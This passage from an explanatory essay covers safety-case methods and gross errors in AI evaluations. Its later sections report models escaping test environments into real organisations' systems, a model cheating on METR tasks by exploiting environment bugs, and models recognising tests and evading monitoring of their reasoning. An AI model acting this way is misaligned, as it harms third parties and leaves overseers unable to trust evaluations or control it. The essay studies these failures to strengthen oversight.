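| Less | Too little water reaches the plant | Dirt in the tank's filter | Plant overheats slowly | Inspect the filter every month |
| Reverse | Water runs backward through idle pump B | Nothing blocks the return path | Much of pump A's water goes back to the tank | Fit a one-way valve |

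A fault tree that includes only pumps failing to start would leave out the reverse flow, because both pumps are in working order. But a HAZOP team usually works from a diagram of pipes and valves, which does not show the basement. If the team writes "both pumps fail" without asking what could make them fail together, it will miss the flood.

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, analysts list the commands that people and machines give to control a system. For each command, they consider whether harm could follow if the controller omits it, gives it at all, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For example, omitting "start pump B" is dangerous when pump A delivers too little water. The analysts then look for ways this could happen. Suppose a technician isolates the flow sensor for a test, and the controller is programmed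 to keep using the last reading. If pump A fails during the test, the controller works as its designers intended but does not start pump B, because the last reading was normal. The analysts therefore add a safety requirement that the controller must start pump B whenever the sensor is isolated.

Bloomfield and Rushby write that failures of complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that work correctly, and that engineers often miss these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. They cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a machine-learning system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. Both analyses found previously unrecognised hazards in the wider social setting.

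### Assumptions and side-claims

Hazard analysis leaves a trail of assumptions, and engineers can collect them in a register. For the pumps, it might contain these entries:

| Assumption | Step that needs it | How to check it | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pump fails 1 time in 1,000 | Estimate for one pump | Compare records for the same model | The owner buys another model |
| One pump can cool the plant | Claim that cooling fails only if both pumps fail | Measure the flow at full heat | The plant raises its output |
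| Nothing disables both pumps at once | Multiplication of the two rates | Inspect shared rooms, power and staff | The building or the maintenance contract changes |

The last column would have been the useful one for Ariane 5, because an entry naming the Ariane 4 trajectory would have prompted a new check when the rocket changed.

In the safety case, the third assumption becomes a side-claim, because multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if that assumption is true. Side-claims can be harder to state than they look. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, consider a system that is safe if either of two components works. They conclude that the argument must cover the first working alone, the second working alone, and both working together, since the two might interfere with each other. For example, two pumps running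 at once might draw water faster than the tank's outlet can supply it.

The most demanding side-claim is that engineers have identified all the hazards. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests supporting it with evidence that a team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. This evidence shows how well the team searched, but a team that carefully carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) on the wrong diagram could provide the same evidence and still miss hazards.

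### One doubt from start to finish

Suppose the top-level claim is that backup cooling fails fewer than 5 times in a million demands. The subclaims give each pump's failure rate, and the side-claim is that the pumps fail independently. The calculated failure rate for backup cooling is then 1 in a million demands.

Reviewers can attack different parts of this argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* distinguishes three kinds of defeater: rebutting defeaters give a reason a claim is false, undermining defeaters cast doubt on evidence, and undercutting defeaters attack an inference. A record showing that cooling failed twice last year would rebut the top-level claim. Discovering that the maintenance log omits some failures would undermine the pump failure rates. The flood undercuts the step of multiplying those rates, because the result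 would be wrong even if both rates were exact.

A reviewer who notices that the pumps share a basement might first attach a vague doubt to the side-claim, such as "something could stop both pumps". Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues set out, the side-claim and every claim that depends on it, including the top-level one, immediately become "unsupported". They do not become "false", because a doubt about one step does not show that the conclusion is wrong. An engineer then investigates, finds the old water mark on the wall, and makes the doubt more specific: "a flood would stop both pumps".

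What happens next depends on what else the engineer finds:

- If the pumps and their electrical supply can run underwater, the engineer **refutes** the defeater with evidence of this. The defeater stays in the file as a comment, so that the next reviewer who thinks of floods can find the answer.
- If a flood would stop the pumps, the engineers **repair** the system, for example by moving pump B upstairs. They must then revise the argument and search for hazards again, because a pump high above the tank may fail to draw water.
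- If the remaining risk is negligible, the owner can **accept** it as a residual risk and record why. That would be reasonable for a meteorite strike with a probability of 1 in a billion. It would not be for the flood, whose probability of 100 in a million is twenty times the limit in the top-level claim.

Acceptance is the easiest of these to misuse, as the "Tolerable" rating of the Nimrod fire hazard showed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to consider how likely it is that they have wrongly judged a doubt negligible, and the worst that could happen if they have. *Defeater Cards*, a 2026 proposal for documenting defeaters, would record each defeater's severity, why it was raised or dismissed, and the assumptions behind that judgment, so that reviewers can check the reasoning later.

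A doubt stays open until every part of it is answered. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK. A reviewer objects that any of the three may work now but soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED answers the objection only for the bulb, so the claim about the light remains unsupported until someone investigates the switch and wiring. The doubt also shows that the original claim was badly worded, since people expect a working light to last.

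### Why a lower score does not settle the doubt

A reviewer with a doubt about the conceptual model could instead reduce the confidence score for the top-level claim. Suppose the pump case has five parts, all of which must hold. Assessors are 99 percent confident in four of them and 90 percent confident in the fifth, which concerns flood protection. Multiplying these figures gives about 86 percent confidence in the whole case. If the assessors delete the part about floods, the result rises to 96 percent because the case no longer covers that hazard.

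Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that removing any branch raises the calculated confidence, so they check the logic first. Unless the removed branch was redundant, the remaining subclaims no longer entail the claim above them, and the case fails before anyone calculates confidence.

A manager also cannot tell from a score what to do. If a reviewer lowers the score from 96 to 90 percent because of general unease, the flood risk is still there, and nobody has a reason to visit the basement. If the pumps turn out to work underwater, the deduction was unnecessary. Someone who must decide before the doubt is resolved is right to be less confident, but also needs an estimate of the harm if the doubt is justified, which the score does not contain. At Fukushima, lowering confidence in the plant's safety by 10 percent would not have shown how high the water might rise, whereas including the disputed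 description of the trench would have added a specific large wave to the estimate.

### Assurance 2.0 and the weight of evidence

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and challenging safety cases, turns these priorities into a procedure. Each step in the argument should be deductive, or as close to deductive as developers can make it. *CoDefeater*, a 2024 study of defeaters, describes the more usual approach, in which subclaims support a conclusion but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby object that if the subclaims merely suggest the conclusion, the step is either wrong or missing a subclaim, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their requirement moves uncertainty about the world into a side-claim, where a reviewer can find and challenge it, but cannot remove that uncertainty.

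The finished argument must also be indefeasible, meaning no credible new information would change the conclusion. Developers may leave known doubts unresolved if they have good reason to think those doubts would not affect the decision. Bloomfield and colleagues still allow for less than full confidence in an indefeasible case, because people make these judgments and no hazard analysis is certain to be perfect.

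Assessors weigh evidence by how well it separates a claim from its negation. If C is the claim and E the evidence, one measure, which comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

A safety case might claim that the pumps will cool the plant during a flood. Ten years of successful monthly tests in a dry basement are about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the tests provide almost no evidence about floods. Testing the pumps underwater would provide stronger evidence. If they would pass 95 percent of the time when the claim is true and 5 percent of the time when it is false, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 19 and would raise an assessor's confidence in the claim from 50 to 95 percent.

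That result depends on the assessor's list of ways the claim could be false. The pumps might leak, but the electrical switchgear in the same basement might also fail, as it did at Fukushima. If the test uses an outside power supply, pumps with bad switchgear will still pass 95 percent of the time. If the two faults are equally likely, the chance of passing when the claim is false is then the average of 5 and 95 percent, or 50 percent. The ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, and the assessor's confidence falls from 95 to about 66 percent.

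Another measure, from Keynes, compares confidence in the claim with and without the evidence: log [P(C | E) / P(C)]. If an expert goes from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), the measure is 0.26 in base 10. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm" and suggest using Good's measure to probe further. They also show that a second piece of evidence helps most when, given the first, we would expect it only if the claim were true. After an underwater test of the pumps, an inspection showing that the switchgear is waterproof would add more than another test of the same pumps, whose result would surprise nobody.

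Their best example of misread evidence comes from the US Army Air Force, which wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft with badly damaged engines were not coming back, and advised putting armour where there were no holes. The counts were accurate, but using them to justify armouring the fuselage would have relied on a wrong model of how aircraft came to be in the sample, which contained only those that had survived.

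### Arguing the opposite

In eliminative argumentation, engineers start from the claim that a system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by eliminating the reasons it might be false. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein turned it into a method for safety cases. For an electric light, engineers would claim that it is faulty and then rule out a bad bulb, a bad switch and bad wiring.

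An engineer who builds an eliminative argument by reversing each step of a positive case will make mistakes. A positive case might show that cooling works if both pumps start, but it does not follow that cooling fails if pump A does not start, since pump B may be enough. Eliminative argumentation also needs the same side-claim about unknown hazards as a positive case, because refuting every listed reason the system might be unsafe establishes safety only if the list is complete.

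Its supporters sometimes report progress as a count of resolved defeaters, called a "Baconian probability". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* explains that 8|10 means eight out of ten, not 80 percent, and that nobody has defined how much each resolved doubt adds to confidence. A team can also easily inflate the count by adding ten trivial doubts and refuting them all, which turns 8|10 into 18|20 while the two serious doubts are still open. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

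A counter-case is a complete argument that the system is unsafe, or that its safety case does not show that it is safe. A defeater attacks one step and can leave the rest of the safety case's model in place, whereas the writer of a counter-case can start with a different model. For the pumps, the writer might start with the building and consider everything that could disable the basement. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases for disagreements about values, where two technically sound arguments may rest on different judgments about which risks are tolerable. The external reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case also wrote counter-cases.

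### Limiting harm when the analysis is wrong

Even a thorough search will miss some faults, so engineers also design systems to survive a mistaken analysis. One way is to add margin, such as by placing the pumps two metres above the highest recorded flood. The extra height protects the pumps if engineers have underestimated the flood, but not if there is a fire.

A guard is a simple device that monitors a system and acts when the system leaves a safe range. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to monitoring an animal's health by temperature, breathing and heart rate, which requires no detailed model of its organs. The pump plant could have a plug that melts when the plant overheats and releases water from a tank on the roof. Suppose the plug fails 1 time in 100. If nothing that disables the pumps also affects the plug or the tank, the chance of losing all cooling falls from 101 in a million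 to about 1 in a million. The plug works during a flood even if nobody thought of floods, because it responds to heat from any cause. If releasing the water depended on a control box in the basement, the flood would disable that too, and the risk would stay at about 100 in a million.

Guards have drawbacks. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses a self-driving car's automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple sensor such as radar and a model of how the car moves. Engineers can give strong assurance that it works in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it doesn't protect against other hazards, and a false alarm may cause a rear-end collision.

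Defence in depth adds further layers. In the same example, the car's main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. A separate, intermediate safety system could treat the object as possibly dangerous and change lanes earlier. This system relies on machine learning and cannot have strong assurance, but it only has to make emergency braking less frequent. Engineers must design the layers together, or conflicts between them will stop the car unnecessarily.

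Recovery matters most for events beyond the design basis. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to events that designers planned for from resilience to those they dismissed as incredible or never imagined. Redundancy is often enough for the first kind, but the second may require varied components and spare resources, which cost more and can reduce performance in ordinary conditions. For example, a hose connection on the plant's outer wall would let a fire engine supply water whatever had happened to the pumps. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that recovery does not help when harm is irreversible, and suggest using the same techniques in such cases to detect near misses and give early warning.

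### Objections to safety cases

Leveson objects that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. She prefers hazard analysis, in which they look for ways the system could be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept her criticism and call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. They recommend using defeaters and counter-cases to counteract them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, a 2024 paper on checking assurance cases by computer, also presents the active search for defeaters as a way to reduce confirmation bias.

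The remedy is only partial, because developers who choose their own defeaters can choose ones that are easy to rebut. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. Bias can also affect hazard analysis, even after a team has found the hazard. Boeing's engineers, for example, considered an unwanted MCAS movement but underrated it.

Another criticism is that safety cases become paperwork, as the Nimrod case did. Rushby and Bloomfield (2021), in *Assurance 2.0*, concede that people see traditional assurance as an obstacle to innovation, and as often costly and slow. They argue that a more rigorous method can be faster, partly because engineers can reuse standard arguments. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that safety engineers already question their arguments but often do so implicitly. Writing the doubts down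 lets later reviewers check them, but it also gives reviewers more to read, and those who sign without reading will still miss a documented defeater.

Critics can also point out that there is always another doubt to investigate. Indefeasibility is supposed to provide the stopping point, but a team that thinks of few doubts will believe it has reached that point too early. Barrett and colleagues offer a more practical way to order the work, ranking defeaters by how much each could affect the argument's logic and the confidence in it, how likely it is to be true, and how much effort it would take to resolve. This helps a team prioritize the doubts it has listed but does not show how many it has missed.

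Software inspectors have borrowed a method from ecology to estimate how many defeaters remain undiscovered. Suppose two reviewers working separately find 12 and 10 serious defeaters, 8 of which are the same, for a total of 14 different ones. If the reviewers are independent and every defeater is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15, which leaves about one undiscovered. If the reviewers share a blind spot, the true number could be much higher, so a low estimate is a reason to bring in a different kind of reviewer before stopping.

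### Evidence that structured arguments improve safety

Most of the published work tests the methods on examples or describes their use. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports by Diemert and Joyce, and by others, that eliminative argumentation has been used successfully on real systems. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) applies the approach to building assurance in stages. *CoDefeater* uses two case studies to examine whether language models can find defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the practical handling of defeaters needs further evaluation.

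None of these studies compares accidents in systems with and without structured safety cases, and such a comparison would be difficult. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, but it also changed the regulator responsible, so a later fall in accidents could have had several causes. Serious accidents are also rare. If safety cases cut the accident rate from 2 to 1 per 1,000 projects, a study would need roughly 23,000 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

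A smaller experiment could test whether the methods find gross errors. Researchers could plant errors in a set of safety cases, as Stewart and Melchers did with wind-load calculations, and give the cases to reviewers with and without training in defeaters. Some of the errors would have to be missing hazards, to test the search for omissions. Reviewers could discover these only by comparing the case with drawings or records of the real system.

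## Gross errors in AI evaluations

Evaluators have reported many real errors in AI evaluations, so researchers can learn what such errors look like without planting any. During 2026, AI developers and independent evaluators described tests that ran in the wrong environment, tests that rejected correct answers, and a result that changed more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule. Most of these accounts contain enough detail to work out whether ordinary error bars would have given any warning.

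### Test environments that were not closed off

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests their hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It ran some of these exercises with Irregular, a company that builds such tests. Anthropic assumed that the machines had no internet access and told the models so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and that in six runs the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

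Anthropic discovered this only after OpenAI announced, on 21 July 2026, that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

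The two companies made different mistakes. OpenAI had isolated its environment, but the models got out through a software vulnerability that nobody knew about. Anthropic's machines had an open internet connection, which an engineer could have discovered by trying to load a web page on one. Anthropic lists careful checks of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

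Reading run records is a much slower way to find such a fault. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find the six. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six, and reviewers would have needed a sample of about 55,000 for a 95 percent chance. Other runs may have contained harmless signs of a live connection, which would have made the fault easier to find, but only for a reviewer who was looking for them.

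The evaluation's safety depended on this assumption. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the monitoring and filters it uses to prevent misuse of its public products. It writes that this is safe only if the evaluation is contained. The false assumption was therefore a gross error in the argument that the tests were safe to run, but it probably had little effect on the estimate of how well the models could hack, since six runs are about 0.004 percent of the total.

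As with the Mars Climate Orbiter, two organisations had different understandings of something they shared, and neither checked it directly. Anthropic said it would expand its monitoring of evaluation runs, improve its tools for investigating them and check its vendors more rigorously. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training and organisational changes. Anthropic changed its threat model too. A test network had seemed low-risk if all its targets were fictional, but the company now considers a capable agent in such a network a substantial threat in itself. Meta and Google also had evaluations reach real organisations in 2026, though both companies had believed those evaluations were closed off.

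### Benchmarks that reject correct answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a standard way of scoring the answers. Many coding benchmarks take their problems from open-source software projects. The model receives the existing code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix. It passes if its fix passes hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote to check their own fix. If the tests require something that the description leaves out, a correct fix can fail.

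OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to avoid this problem. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how much the screening missed. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were at fault for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and a second team checked every fault they reported.

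The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4 percent). In 49, the tests required a particular implementation, such as one using a function name that was not in the description. In 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that o3 often failed, so the figure of 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of the full 500. The audit was also likely to miss tests that accept wrong answers, because these would mostly be among the problems that o3 passed, which the engineers did not review.

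The faulty tests made scores too low, but OpenAI also found that some scores were too high because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in their training data, which is known as contamination. To detect it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from three companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months. Nobody knows how many of them GPT-5.2 solved with the help of memory, so OpenAI could not subtract the effect, and it stopped reporting the benchmark.

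OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead because it had found less contamination there. But a contamination check does not show whether the tests are fair, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the tests as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgments, finding 200 broken tasks (27 percent of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken, but the true share could be higher because the other 445 tasks did not get this closer review.

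Most of the faults in SWE-bench Pro also made scores too low, because the tests were too strict or the instructions too vague. Some tests made scores too high by accepting incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models raised their scores by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

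The scores show that models often passed broken tasks. The best pass rate was 80.3 percent, or 587 of 731 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. In about 69 of the 249 tasks, the main fault was that the tests accepted incomplete fixes. At least 36 or so passes therefore came from tasks with a different main fault, and most of those faults should have made passing harder. The models may have guessed the missing requirements or had access to the answers.

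Mathematical benchmarks can have similar faults. FrontierMath, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of very hard problems written by expert mathematicians. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version, released in June, changed 135 problems and removed 12. Together these are 42 percent of the original 350.

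Epoch AI's correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The similar rankings are reassuring for someone choosing between two models, but a safety case usually depends on whether one model is below a certain level of ability, which can't be determined from a ranking.

Suppose a developer treats a score below 50 percent as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. The model can solve 60 percent of properly written problems, but on 42 percent of the test's problems every correct answer is marked wrong, so it scores about 35 percent. With 350 problems, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 30 to 40 percent, which does not account for the faulty problems. Inability arguments are especially vulnerable to this kind of error because it makes a model look less capable than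 it is. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

Faults like these are hard to notice while models are weak, because weak models fail impossible problems and difficult ones alike. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified only when progress slowed near the top of the scale. It also notes that newer models make such audits easier, since they can inspect far more tests and attempted solutions than engineers could read. People still need to check the results. For SWE-bench Pro, the engineers found 49 more broken tasks than the agents did, and the final figure for FrontierMath was higher than the first AI-assisted estimate.

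### Three time horizons for one model

In the benchmark audits, reviewers could usually agree that a test was faulty. An evaluation can also give very different results because nobody has settled what counts as success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person needs for the task, and the model itself often takes less. METR gives each model a set of mostly software tasks, several times each, and fits this curve to the results:

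P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80 percent of two-hour tasks and half of eight-hour tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Its estimate depended on what it did with those runs:

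| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first interval ends at 40 hours and excludes both of the other estimates because of how METR calculates intervals. METR draws thousands of random samples, with replacement, from its groups of related tasks, the tasks in each group and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each sample and records how much the result varies. This variation shows how the horizon might have differed with other tasks or attempts, but it does not include the effect of marking a run differently, because a run that METR has marked as a failure remains a failure in every sample that includes it.

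Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed without cheating, 40 fail and 20 pass by cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 30 to 50 percent. If it counts as success, the rate is 60 percent, which is outside that interval. Discarding the 20 runs gives 50 percent. Ten thousand attempts with the same proportions would narrow the first interval to about 39 to 41 percent, but counting cheating as success instead of failure would still raise the rate by 20 percentage points.

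For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate of the time horizon is at least 24 times the lowest. METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take more than two and a half years.

Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, which matters to anyone asking whether it can replace a programmer. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get a passing result by any means. Discarding the runs would be reasonable if the model cheated on a random selection of tasks, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.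 The choice therefore depends on the threat model. Finding a bug in a test is weak evidence that a model can complete a research project, but it may be relevant to whether the model could get around security controls.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the two higher estimates are extrapolations, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even the number of cheating runs is uncertain, because it depends on METR's ability to detect them and may change with the wording of the instructions. The gross error would have been to report the first row of the table as the model's ability and to treat its interval as the only uncertainty.

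METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak evidence because the question is whether this model has departed from it. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve its report before publication. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

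### A mistake that stayed within the error bars

METR had already found a definite mistake in its calculations, though its effect was much smaller. METR (2026) explains that until 3 March 2026, when fitting curves to the data, its software applied a penalty proportional to β², which favoured small values of β and so made the curves too shallow.

Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks, and there are few longer tasks to show where it begins to fail. If β is 1, the time horizon is 8 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point, the horizon becomes 9.3 hours, about 17 percent longer. METR's correction reduced the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. METR's intervals had not accounted for this mistake either, because the software applied the same penalty to every random sample.

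But the correction was small compared with those intervals, which often extend from about half to twice the estimate. By the usual definition, the penalty was therefore an error but not a gross one. A reader who took the published interval seriously would not have been badly misled. By contrast, the three results for GPT-5.6 Sol involved no arithmetic mistake, yet the choice of rule changed them far more than a reader would expect from the interval.

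METR's post also examines other reasonable analyses, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was about 12 hours. Oddly, if the model had succeeded in every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though its record would have been better. This is because a few failures on easy tasks make the success curve shallower, so it falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. When METR left out the public tasks, the estimate fell by 40 percent, to about 7 hours. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

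The human times are also uncertain. METR reports measuring them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimating the rest. About 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR's rough correction for this noise, together with removing the public tasks, reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to about 5 hours and 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure. METR considers the correction very uncertain, but most of the alternatives it tried lowered the 50 percent horizon of recent models, so the true value may well be in the lower part of the published interval.

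### Sound results carried beyond their conditions

An evaluation can be correct and still mislead people who apply it to something it did not test. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the human times know each project about as well as a new employee would. METR therefore says that an 8-hour time horizon does not mean a model can do a day's work for an experienced professional. Its studies also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors warned that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support (METR, 2026).

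In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this has happened in forecasts. He compares extrapolations of the time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply. At an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. But employees choose which tasks to give the models, and if they assign harder work as the models improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the models' ability. Even then, the comparison would show that a horizon measured on one set of tasks does not carry over directly to another.

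METR has since tried to test a wider range of conditions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update from November that also describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. An evaluator who had only the coding results could easily have expected some of them to be useful.

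Careless use of the time horizon tends to exaggerate what AI can do. A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 could lead readers to underestimate it. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of biology laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second completed the whole series, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

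Because the trial assigned people at random, it is good evidence of how those models affected those novices. Its statistical uncertainty is fairly large because few people in either group finished. A simple calculation gives a 95 percent interval for the difference between the groups from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group.

Even a larger trial would cover only novices and models from mid-2025. If a developer cited the result in the safety case for a model released a year later, the argument would need a side-claim that the newer model is no more helpful in the laboratory, for which the trial provides no evidence. Applying the result to trained biologists would require a similar assumption. Novices may fail because they lack practical skill, which is hard to learn from advice on a screen. People who already have that skill might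 benefit more from the advice, or might already know most of it, and only a test with them could show which is true. The gross error would be in the safety case that cited the trial, even though the trial itself was sound.

### Whether models behave under test as they do in use

Nearly every evaluation of a model's behaviour assumes that the model will act the same way when people use it. This assumption may fail if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it observed substantial awareness of the situation and reasoning about the test environment.

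Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no harmful behaviour. If the tests are representative, the evaluators can be 95 percent confident that the rate of such behaviour is below about 3 in 1,000. Now suppose the model recognises 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 tests are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. If the model recognises every test, the results give no limit. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

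Evaluators rarely know what share of tests a model recognises. They often look for signs of recognition in the reasoning the model writes before it answers, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quotes the company's finding that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume future versions will always be aware of evaluations. That goes further than the evidence he quotes, since an increase in visible signs does not show how often the model recognises a test. But the model's improved ability to evade monitoring makes it harder to treat an absence of signs as proof that it was unaware.

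A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in use. Evaluators can partly check this by comparing runs with and without signs of recognition. If harmful behaviour is about equally common in both, there is less reason to think that recognition changes behaviour, although unspoken recognition could hide a difference. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's instructions told its models that they were in a simulation when their machines were connected to real systems, so how a model acts when it believes nothing is real can also matter outside a test.

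The cheating METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had detected and reported other incidents, so METR considered it a reassuring sign that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would be unlikely to produce one. METR says that finding out whether models have merely become better at evading monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

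## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

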